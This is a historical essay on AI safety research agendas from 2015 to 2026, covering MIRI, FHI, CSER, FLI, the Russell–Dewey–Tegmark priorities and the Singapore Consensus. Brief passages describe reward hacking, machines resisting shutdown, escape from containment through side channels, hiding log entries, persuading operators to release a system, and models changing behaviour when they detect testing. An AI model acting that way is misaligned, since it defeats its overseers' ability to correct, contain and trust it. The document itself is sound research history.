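# Research Agendas for AI Safety since 2015: What They Prioritised and What Came of Them

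## What a research agenda is and who wrote the first ones

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or people losing the ability to correct it. A research agenda in this field is a published document in which researchers name open problems, argue that they matter and invite others to work on them. From late 2014, a few groups published such agendas because they worried about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the work they proposed falls under alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend.

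The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, published its research agenda as part of an effort to attract newcomers to its problems. In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), its director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that the institute had begun 2014 with several open problems, some progress on them and very few people to do the work. Most of its research effort that year therefore went into attracting more people.

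### The parts of an agenda

An agenda starts from an outcome its authors fear. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Someone gives an AI that manages a factory the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the universe into paperclips. Open Philanthropy, a funder that surveyed the field in 2015, stressed that the AI in such stories does harm by pursuing a flawed goal exactly, not by misunderstanding anyone.

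The authors then cut the problem into pieces that different people can work on. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Daniel Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote the broadest of the early agendas. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divide the computer science into four areas:

- verification: showing that a system meets its formal requirements
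- validity: whether a system that meets its formal requirements also behaves as people want
- security: keeping unauthorised people from manipulating the system
- control: people's ability to correct or stop the system once it is running

Verification and validity are easy to confuse. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". An engineer can prove such a theorem and still build a harmful machine, because φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, it will dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The proof may be flawless, but the requirement should have been about the cleanliness of the floor. More proof does not help, since nobody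 has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

The open questions within each area vary widely in difficulty. Russell and colleagues ask how an automated car should pass control back to a person, which an engineering group could start work on now. They also ask how to verify a system that repeatedly rewrites itself, a problem where the obvious methods run into obstacles from Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

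Russell and colleagues justify starting this research before dangerous systems exist by comparing it to home insurance. The chance of AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks need only be non-negligible to justify a modest investment. That argument supports some spending but doesn't favour any particular problem, so an agenda also needs a reason for the problems it chooses. Bostrom gave one in a 2006 progress report, quoted by Sandberg (2024) in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. He favoured questions that are "amenable to analysis" and where new insights would do most to help humanity navigate its future.

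Open Philanthropy raised an objection to starting early. If the largest risks are decades away, the people who eventually face them will understand them better, and today's work may prove redundant. Open Philanthropy weighed this against the time a research field needs to mature and the possibility that the risks would arrive sooner. In a survey Bostrom helped run, many AI researchers gave a 10% chance that within ten years machines would do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Open Philanthropy had not vetted these estimates and was unsure how much weight the details deserved, but it took them as a sign that very powerful AI could arrive relatively soon.

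Finally, a research agenda has an intended reader. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) included an agenda overview under the heading of recruiting, for people who might work on the institute's problems as a full-time career. Russell and colleagues published in *AI Magazine* and addressed the whole field of AI, along with economists, lawyers and philosophers. The difference in audience probably explains much of the difference in breadth between the two agendas.

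### An earlier look, in 2008–09

Leading AI researchers had already considered these worries and mostly set them aside. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scientific society, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. They met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009, after months of discussion by email and telephone. They chose the place partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

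Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, summarised what the three subgroups concluded. The subgroup on long-term outcomes was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But its members agreed on the value of more research into "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems". The subgroup on nearer-term problems discussed privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, smooth transitions between automated and human control, and criminals' use of machine learning in malware. The subgroup on law and ethics discussed liability, the targeting of weapons, and machines that simulate emotion.

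Most of the short-term priorities in the 2015 document are recognisable in that list, and Russell and colleagues present the document as a natural continuation of the panel's work. But the panel lacked urgency. Horvitz and Selman themselves noted that the biologists in 1975 had faced a sudden new power to modify genes, while AI researchers openly called their own field's pace somewhat disappointing.

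Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces a Stanford programme on the social effects of AI to the panel. Horvitz provided the programme's initial funding. According to MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015), the programme's founding paper lists 18 example research areas, two of which amount to the problem of controlling a superintelligence.

### Four small groups outside the mainstream

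The people who did feel urgency worked mostly at the edge of academic computer science or outside it. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Burden (2023) recounts in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that Yudkowsky at first meant to build a safe advanced AI, and that the institute only later turned from speeding up such systems to studying their dangers. From 2013 it concentrated on the mathematics of the problem. It received $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014, and by early 2015 it had four full-time technical researchers, up from one a year before, and 14 affiliated discussion groups around the world.

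In its mid-2014 plan, MIRI called itself the only place offering full-time jobs in this research. That is true only on a narrow reading, because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had also hired technical AI safety researchers, though only two: Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study what the institute called big-picture questions for human civilisation. In the early years, Sandberg writes, it had three salaried researchers besides the director and spent much of its time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because grants were available for it. FHI turned to AI through a book on existential risks in general that Bostrom began in 2009. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. FHI grew to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. Its host, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, froze FHI's fundraising and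 hiring from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who worked there, blames the faculty's bureaucracy, but he acknowledges that his report is a member's account and not an unbiased one.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) grew out of a conversation in a shared taxi in Copenhagen in 2011, when the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn told the philosopher Huw Price that he spent much of his time persuading people to worry about AI. The astronomer Martin Rees joined them as the third founder, although he had earlier placed the prophets of a technological "singularity" at or beyond "the visionary fringe", as Burden notes. They filled the advisory board with eminent scientists "to counter any perception of flakiness", as Price put it in a quotation in Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015). They announced the centre in November 2012, before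 it had premises or long-term money, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, and Tallinn paid for the set-up. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*, and the team later grew to fourteen.

So CSER had almost nobody to write an agenda when the others were writing theirs, and the priorities it published later are looser. CSER's *Risks from artificial intelligence* separates safety (accidents with powerful systems) from security (misuse, and arms races between developers) and calls for work on both without listing open problems. The *CSER special issue* on the future of research into catastrophic risk, which Adrian Currie edited, comes closest to an agenda. Its fifteen papers, many from a 2016 conference, deal with how to conceive of existential risks, communicate them and assign responsibility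 for them. AI is one of several subjects in the issue, as it is at CSER generally, alongside biological and environmental risks.

The youngest of the four, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), launched at MIT in May 2014, according to its *Our history*. Volunteers ran it at first, with co-founder Victoria Krakovna as coordinator. FLI describes its mission as steering powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. Its strength was bringing people together. In January 2015 it hosted the Puerto Rico conference, whose attendees commented on the priorities that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark were drafting, and it published the open letter that accompanied them.

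MIRI described a division of labour in which it would define problems and make technical progress, while FHI, CSER, FLI and others handled outreach, built coalitions and dealt with funders and policymakers. It added that the real division was messier, since FHI also did technical work. The four groups overlapped in people and money, so their agreement that AI posed an existential risk did not amount to four independent opinions. Tallinn was a major donor to MIRI and co-founded both CSER and FLI. Dewey worked at FHI while co-writing the priorities linked to FLI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became CSER's founding executive director.

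### What changed by 2015

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides, Bart Selman, Horvitz's co-chair on the AAAI panel, described how opinion had changed in the five years after it. In 2009, he wrote, researchers had seen no great need for immediate action and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of them thought progress was accelerating dramatically. He mainly attributed this to machine perception starting to work. For decades, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that some other component would supply the sights and sounds. Stanley, a self-driving car of 2005, "drove around 'blind'". Neural networks, whose core idea dates from the mid-1980s, had since closed much of this gap in perception with several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman added that the field had not seen this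 coming and that many researchers had given up on neural networks.

AI in 2014 could do little compared with AI a decade later. Russell and colleagues list its successes as speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, legged locomotion and question answering, with a separate system for each. AI lacked common sense. Selman gives the example of a sentence about a large ball that crashed right through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". His open questions included whether a machine could work out, as a child can, that the table was made of Styrofoam. The headline of the University of Georgia's *AI Newsletter* (2015) reflects the mood in one university department: super-AI was years away, if it ever came, "but people still worry".

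They worried partly because of *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom argued that AI could go quickly from human level to something far more capable. He also argued that a highly intelligent system need not have sensible or humane goals, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Whatever its final goal, he reasoned, a system will usually do better at it by staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources. A powerful system with a slightly wrong goal would then have reason to compete with people for resources and resist their interference.

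Open Philanthropy found Bostrom's argument plausible but noted that it assumes a system that is broad in scope and is an agent, meaning that it predicts the consequences of its possible actions, scores them and picks the best. Narrower tools might arrive first and change the situation before any such agent existed. Bostrom's answer was that people would have strong incentives to give their tools more general abilities. Open Philanthropy found the book's published critics less convincing, because many of them argued against a scenario Bostrom had not described, in which machines are conscious and have negative emotions.

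The field remained tiny despite the attention. Very little of the existing work came from people with real expertise in machine learning. MIRI and FHI each ran on about $1 million a year, and Open Philanthropy had no budget figures for CSER, FLI or the Stanford programme because they were too new. The entrepreneur Elon Musk's gift of $10 million to FLI for research grants in 2015 was several times what the two established institutes spent in a year. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) credits the response to Bostrom's book and to FLI's conference with fuelling the institute's expansion.

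### The main agendas

MIRI's agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, came out around the start of 2015, within weeks of the Stanford paper and the FLI priorities. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, compared the agendas of the first few years and found that several later ones tried to bring "lofty" problems down to concrete machine learning. They put three documents in this group: one by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, one by Jessica Taylor and colleagues at MIRI, and one by Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. They also include an agenda by Ion Stoica and colleagues at Berkeley, but remark that its connection to human-level AI "has all but vanished", so the table below leaves it out.

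Later authors widened the subject again. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, who had set up FHI's governance programme the year before, published an agenda on AI governance, meaning the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* presents a 2020 agenda on cooperation and conflict involving advanced AI. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger addressed AI systems that serve several parties at once, which they found missing from MIRI's agenda. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024) follows on from the Stanford study. In 2025 a conference in Singapore produced a consensus list of research priorities.

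| Year | Author | Main readership | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Horvitz, for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study | Those who would carry on the study | Effects of AI on society over the long run |
| 2014–15 | Soares and Fallenstein (MIRI) | Mathematicians and computer scientists new to the field | Mathematical foundations for aligning a superintelligence |
| 2015 | Russell and colleagues | AI researchers, economists, lawyers, ethicists | Economics, law and technical robustness, near-term and long-term |
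| 2016 | Amodei, Olah and colleagues | Machine-learning researchers | Accidents in learning systems, such as harmful side effects |
| 2016 | Taylor and colleagues (MIRI) | Machine-learning researchers | Alignment of advanced machine-learning systems |
| 2017 | Leike, Martic and colleagues (DeepMind) | Machine-learning researchers | Safety problems in simple test environments |
| 2018 | Dafoe (FHI) | Social scientists and policy researchers | AI governance |
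| 2020 | Center on Long-Term Risk | Researchers on advanced AI | Cooperation and conflict involving AI systems |
| 2020 | Critch and Krueger | Technical AI researchers | Existential safety, including AI that serves several parties |
| 2024 | Authors in the line of the Stanford study | Researchers, policymakers, practitioners | Ten priorities for research, policy and practice |
| 2025 | Participants in the Singapore conference | AI researchers and governments | Shared priorities for technical safety research |

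## Priorities agreed at conferences, from Puerto Rico to Singapore

The priorities that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote go back to a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee, including Russell, Tegmark, the three founders of DeepMind, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel six years before. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided funding and organisational support. The organisers excluded journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. They did not make the meeting public until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

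The programme had four themes: the economy, law and ethics, how and when people might create human-level AI, and what would follow if they did. On the Sunday afternoon Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, with Yudkowsky on the panel. Selman had co-chaired the 2009 AAAI panel, a subgroup of which had wanted to tell the public how unlikely such an explosion was, and he now shared a session with people who had warned of one.

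No session dealt with verification or computer security, although these subjects take up much of the finished document, so they probably came from the drafters. Russell and colleagues credit János Kramár and Richard Mallah, two of the local organisers, with major input to the first version. The attendees then commented on it.

More than 8,000 people signed the open letter that accompanied the document, but they agreed to much less than the document contains. In the letter, Russell and colleagues make one recommendation, for more research to ensure that increasingly capable AI is robust and beneficial, and they cite the priorities only as examples of such research. They mention "potential pitfalls" but never extinction, which helps explain why Stephen Hawking, the head of Nvidia, and the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun could all sign it. The signatures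 are good evidence that by 2015 a prominent researcher could worry about AI in public without embarrassment, but not that 8,000 people wanted work on specific priorities such as verifying programs that rewrite themselves.

### The short-term list

Russell and colleagues divide their priorities into short-term and long-term ones. The short-term priorities begin with economics. They ask in what order machines will take over jobs, which markets AI will disrupt, and whether GDP per head would still be a useful measure in a heavily automated economy. On unemployment, they point to groups who have lived without needing to work, from the aristocrats of antiquity to many citizens of present-day Qatar, and ask what determines whether such people flourish. Economists and psychologists could study most of this without waiting for better AI.

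The part on law and ethics opens with liability. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, the manufacturers might face 20,000 lawsuits over the deaths that remained. Russell and colleagues ask which legal framework would preserve the safety gain. They also ask how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage, and how the right to privacy should apply to machines that can interpret camera footage and emails. This part also covers lethal autonomous weapons.

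For AI policy in general, they list six criteria for judging a proposal: whether compliance can be checked, whether it can be enforced, whether the proposal reduces risk, whether it avoids stifling useful technology, whether anyone would adopt it, and whether it can adapt as circumstances change. They leave open how to weigh these against each other, which is the hard part, since the measures that would reduce risk most may be the ones nobody will adopt.

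### Four ways for a system to fail

The third short-term area is computer science, divided into verification, validity, security and control. All except security come with a question: "Did I build the system right?" for verification, "Did I build the right system?" for validity, and "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" for control.

Verification already worked for some ordinary software. Engineers had mathematically checked seL4, the core of an operating system, against a formal specification, which gave a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Russell and colleagues hoped that AI developers could build on such foundations, verify the parts of an AI system separately and combine the guarantees. They saw two obstacles. The first was that the correctness of an ordinary program depends on a machine whose behaviour the programmer knows, whereas a robot acts in a world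 its designer only partly knows. Engineers can instead prove a weaker theorem, that the robot acts correctly given what it knows.

The other obstacle is learning. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule is wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases". In the simplest textbook case, the system chooses among N possible rules, one of which is perfect. The guarantee then holds once the number of training examples n reaches

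n = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

If a rule consists of a million on/off settings, N is 2 to the power of a million. For an error rate of one in a thousand with 99% confidence, the formula requires about 690 million examples, each drawn independently from the same source. A robot's observations don't meet that condition once it starts moving, because its actions affect what it sees next. Learning systems often do well on far fewer examples, but the theorem then doesn't guarantee their error rate.

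Even a completed proof depends on the assumptions φ. If an engineer proves that a delivery robot always stops in time on a dry floor, the proof does not guarantee that it will stop in time on a wet one.

A proof doesn't help either if the requirement ψ is wrong, as it was for the vacuum cleaner that dumps its own dirt. Suppose a room holds 100 grams of dirt. A machine that cleans it once collects 100 grams. A machine that empties its container onto the carpet nine times, cleaning up again each time, collects 1,000 grams. By the stated requirement it is ten times as good, although the room ends up no cleaner. The total it can collect also has no upper limit, so a machine that is better at planning will waste more time. If the requirement is corrected to a clean floor, the machine gains nothing by dumping dirt.

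That repair is easy because everybody knows what a clean floor is, but nobody can write down an equivalent goal for a system that acts across many domains. Russell and colleagues give the example of turning a whole body of law into a goal for a machine. Even a literal version is far beyond anyone's ability, and it would work badly because legislators expect people with shared human values to apply their words flexibly.

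In the long-term part, Russell and colleagues therefore propose systems that learn what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a system watches someone act and infers their goal. The researchers also warn that in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a numerical reward, a sophisticated system might manipulate the reward signal or take control of it. This is an extreme case of what is now called reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

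On security, Russell and colleagues begin with familiar concerns, including software flaws such as the Heartbleed bug, the use of machine learning in attack and defence, and how AI systems on a network should decide which other systems to trust. For the long term, they add the threat from an AI system itself. If nobody has solved validity and control, it may be necessary to run a system in a "container" that limits what it can affect. They suggest designing the system and its container together, because containing an arbitrary system may be too difficult.

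The short-term questions about control are mostly about how to divide work between people and machines. A person may approve each action ("in the loop") or supervise and step in when necessary ("on the loop"). Automated cars were the obvious place to test how control should pass between the two. The long-term difficulty, which Bostrom described, is that a machine pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Systems without this tendency are called corrigible, a term from MIRI's work. Russell and colleagues also suggest giving systems goals of limited scope, and running experiments on simple systems to see whether they try to acquire resources.

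Using the same four headings for both horizons was probably a diplomatic choice as well as a scientific one, because it let an engineer who tests car software and a philosopher who fears superintelligence find their problems in one list. In the short-term part, systems fail because of a bug, a badly chosen requirement, a clumsy handover or an outside attacker, whereas in the long-term part the system itself may work against its overseers. Testers would then have to consider whether the system is behaving well because it is being tested.

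### Testing the insurance argument

The home-insurance argument for the long-term research is easier to judge with numbers. Let p be the probability of an AI catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, f the fraction of the risk that the research removes, and C the cost of the research. On a simple expected-value calculation, the research is worth its cost if

p × f × L > C

To take purely illustrative figures, if the research costs $10 million and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, p × f has to exceed one in ten million. If the probability of catastrophe is 1%, the research pays for itself by removing one hundred-thousandth of the risk. If the probability is one in 10,000, it has to remove a thousandth. So people whose estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold can still agree to fund the research, which was the purpose of the argument in 2015.

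Its weak point is f. An insurer is obliged to pay if the house burns down, but research on the long-term priorities may not work. If researchers study the wrong kind of system, f is zero and no value of p makes up for it. If their results also help companies to build dangerous systems sooner, f could be negative. Open Philanthropy's objection that people closer to the danger will understand it better also concerns f.

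The word "modest" matters too. If the research costs $10 billion and the probability is 1%, it has to remove a hundredth of the risk, and a funder would want some evidence that it can. Using a higher value for L, the loss from extinction, doesn't help, because with a large enough L almost any project passes the test and the calculation can't help anyone choose between them. The argument is good enough to justify the first few million dollars in a neglected field, but it is a poor guide to how much more to spend or on which problem.

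### What the longer survey added

FLI also compiled a much longer document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, partly to give ideas to people applying for its grants. The survey reuses much of the text of the priorities document and adds material from MIRI's agenda, from a workshop in Oxford on that agenda, and from Muehlhauser's list of strategic projects.

The new chapter on forecasting bears directly on p in the calculation above. The compilers ask whether most early AI scientists believed that human-level AI was near, or only a few did. They propose forecasting tournaments with horizons of five and ten years. They also ask how much progress comes from faster hardware and how much from better algorithms, and cite a study by Katja Grace of MIRI, who found that in six areas algorithms had mattered nearly as much as hardware. Another question is what would happen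 if several projects approached superintelligence at once. Competition might make each project careless, or a balance of power might let the projects watch one another. The compilers cite work on both sides and leave the question open.

The chapter on policy and collaboration is one page long. Its questions include whether rules should apply to software, hardware, projects or individuals, and what happens when one country bans a technology in which others are investing heavily. Questions elsewhere in the document include under what conditions a government would take over an AI project, and whether a large project could stay secret, as the Manhattan Project did. In early 2015 these were little more than topics for possible future research.

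The survey also includes practical questions about "containers", such as whether a computer without a network connection could leak information through radio waves, vibrations or small changes in its power use, and whether an AI could hide entries in its own log files by mixing in control characters. It also covers the question of who could resist a machine that tries to talk its operators into releasing it, and suggests replicating an experiment in which a person plays the AI and tries to persuade someone to let it out.

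One of their questions, whether people could put a general AI in a virtual environment without it noticing, remains particularly relevant. In 2026, participants in the second Singapore conference reported that some leading models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which makes some test results hard to trust.

### Singapore, 2025 and 2026

FLI held further conferences modelled on the first. CSER (2017) describes the January 2017 conference at Asilomar as a sequel to Puerto Rico, and another followed in Puerto Rico in 2019. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore, at a conference hosted by the government, to agree on priorities for technical safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI) says the organisers wanted research areas that were "broadly agreed to be valuable".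 In *Strengthening global AI safety*, officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority describe the aim as a practical research agenda that countries could share.

An eight-member planning committee wrote the first draft of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025). Russell and Tegmark were again involved. The other members were Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of Mila in Montreal, Dawn Song of Berkeley, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The committee drew mostly on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chaired and 33 governments backed, and on about a dozen existing agendas by companies, government institutes and academics. It then sent the draft to all participants and revised it over several rounds of comments.

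The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is dated 8 May, twelve days after the meeting, and describes itself as a living document. With a draft in circulation and so little time afterwards, the committee's outline probably determined more of the content than the discussion did. The same seems to have been true in Puerto Rico, judging from the programme. Singapore, however, involved a much wider range of people. In 2015 every university speaker on the programme came from North America or Britain. The 2025 contributors included staff of Chinese research institutes and of government bodies in Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

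The authors of 2025 sorted research by the stage at which it protects people:

- risk assessment: measuring how severe and how likely a harm is
- development: building systems that do what people want
- control: monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong

The idea is defence in depth, where a later layer may catch what an earlier one misses. A company might test whether its model helps people plan cyberattacks, train the model to refuse, and filter its answers in case the training fails.

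The second conference took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. Its steering committee had fourteen members, one of them from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out in July. Its biggest change was to add a fourth area, societal resilience, meaning the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand AI failures and misuse. In 2025 this had been a single paragraph at the end of the part on control. The contributors made it a separate area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also moved monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, such as tracing the origin of a harmful model, from control to resilience.

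Deliberate misuse became a higher priority. The contributors report a steep rise in cyberattacks with AI and in AI-made sexual images of real people. New models had raised the number of vulnerabilities that people found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. The related subject of safety in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, also grew. The contributors put these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A company can filter requests to a model on its own servers, but a user who has downloaded a model can delete the filter. The contributors judge that keeping dangerous material out of the training data is the hardest safeguard to remove. Since that won't stop everyone, they also want society to be better prepared for misuse.

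A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Least privilege, for example, means that an agent receives only the access its task requires, and interruptibility means that people can stop it while it is running. The contributors consider some of the principles well established, but others, particularly those for groups of interacting agents, remain open research.

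They also noticed that developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, including in safety tests, which may make the supervision itself hard for people to check. Earlier drafters had hardly had to consider this problem. The 2015 question about control, whether builders can fix a system after getting it wrong, therefore also applies to the supervising system.

### The headings of 2015 and 2026 compared

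| 2015 | 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Verification, under development | Covers evidence of many kinds, including adversarial testing, as well as proof |
| Validity | Specification and validation, under development | Same question under a new name, with recent harms to users as examples |
| Security | No single heading | Split among resistance to attacks, open-weight models and secure testing |
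| Control | Control | Monitoring and intervention, including AI that supervises AI |
| Economics | No heading | Effects on jobs and inequality appear only as things to measure |
| Law and ethics | No heading | Some questions survive as "pluralistic and legal alignment" |
| No heading | Risk assessment | Tests of what existing models can do and tend to do |
| No heading | Societal resilience | Preparation for failures and misuse that prevention misses |

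The term "validity" changed meaning between the documents. In the Singapore texts, it means how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. What Russell and colleagues called validity is now "validation", which the glossary explains with their old question, "did I build the right system?" All three documents quote a 1994 remark by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that "society will reject autonomous agents" unless someone can credibly make them safe.

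This continuity is unsurprising, since two of the same authors were involved throughout, and it is weak evidence of foresight. Verification and validation are standard engineering terms that would have suited almost any technology, and what they covered changed a great deal. In 2015 the model for verification was a mathematical proof like the one for seL4. In 2025 the participants wrote that nobody could yet use formal methods to give strong assurances about the behaviour of leading systems, although they still wanted work on these methods.

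These topics were dropped because of the scope the Singapore groups chose. Both groups covered only technical research, not policy, and concentrated on general-purpose AI. In 2026 this excluded self-driving cars, which Russell and colleagues had used as an example in almost every short-term section. Autonomous weapons also disappeared, apart from a suggestion to test whether general vision models make drones easier to misuse. These problems remained, but computer scientists can reach a consensus more easily when they leave out policy questions such as who should be liable for a crash.

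Risk assessment is the most important addition. Russell and colleagues had almost nothing to test in 2015, since each system of the time did one narrow task. By 2026 researchers could run "uplift studies", which compare how well people with and without an AI system perform a dangerous task, such as planning a biological attack. The case for funding, which in 2015 had rested on a catastrophe that might never happen, changed accordingly. The 2026 contributors could point to safety incidents that had affected millions of users, but for the largest risks they still depended on something like the insurance argument.

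### What a consensus can settle

The 2025 Singapore Consensus states that experts disagree about loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate beyond human control with no clear way to regain it. Some consider it implausible within the next several years, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest probability but deserves attention because it would be so severe. All of them could still support research on measuring the risk. Members of the 2009 AAAI panel similarly doubted the intelligence explosion but recommended more research. Such conferences are good at getting people to agree on research questions, which can happen long before they agree on the answers.

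They are much worse at ranking. In 2026 the contributors added a note for policymakers that identifies urgent research in seven areas, from cyber misuse and biological weapons to mental health and loss of control. The note doesn't rank the areas or divide money among them. A government that could fund only two would need some estimate of p and f for each area, and experts disagree about those numbers. A committee that needs more than 100 people to accept its text has every reason to include two problems without ranking them, whereas an author working alone can say that one matters more and defend the claim.

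The process also favours research that rivals can share without losing much competitive advantage. Both Singapore texts emphasise these "areas of mutual interest" and compare them to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. This is a sensible starting point for companies and governments that distrust each other, but some important research is harder to share. The 2025 participants note that methods for drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, although evaluators need them to find out what a model can do. Whether companies should slow down is even more contentious, and is one of the policy questions that the drafters had excluded.

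No one has to act on the list, either. The contributors took part as individuals, and their views do not bind their employers or governments. They observe that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will achieve little without stronger incentives and accountability. For sexual images of children, they judge the science to be comparatively mature and attribute the remaining gap mainly to slow standardisation and adoption.

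Singapore's government has since gone beyond research lists. In September 2026, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan argued that it was too late to ask for a pause and that the world needed institutions able to set safeguards and standards (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). A month later, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Shared incident reporting had been on the Singapore list since 2025. For the pilot to work, companies and governments would have to tell their rivals about their own failures, which the scientists at the conferences could recommend but could not commit them to do.

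## MIRI's case for mathematical foundations

As two authors at a small institute, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) could be more selective than a conference of a hundred people. Their agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, covers six research topics and leaves out others that Russell and colleagues put near the top of their list. They first published it as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. According to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, the institute changed the title in 2016 to distinguish the document from a second agenda. The new title also gave its name to agent foundations, which is mathematical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making, meant to underpin alignment.

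Soares and Fallenstein start by asking how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to state beneficial goals formally, and how to make the agent cooperate while developers correct the mistakes that early versions will contain. Four of the agenda's six topics concern reliability: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. The other two, value specification and error tolerance, address the second and third questions. Reliability takes up the most space because it offered the most questions that researchers could start on immediately.

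### Theory before practice

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, which had found a strange way to make an oscillator. The circuit it produced used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm could not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing is not enough for a system more capable than its testers, because it will have options that nobody thought to test. They wanted developers to know exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why its design solves that problem. They thought researchers could already work on specifying the problem, although explaining why a design solves it has to wait until there is a design.

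Soares and Fallenstein wanted a description of general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows from the one before, while nothing in a chess position dictates the next move. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle. It would list every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, then work backwards from the final positions to find the best move now. No computer can search this whole tree of moves. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking ahead just ten moves (five by each side) means about 590 trillion sequences. But a programmer who understands the tree knows what a practical shortcut is supposed to approximate.

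The chess analogy is a good argument that such a description would be useful, but a weaker argument that it has to come first. Soares and Fallenstein admit that engineers have often built things before anyone had the theory, but argue that the order matters here because a mistake could be catastrophic. Chess was also an unusually easy case, since Shannon began with exact rules and an exact definition of winning.

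### World-models, decisions and logical uncertainty

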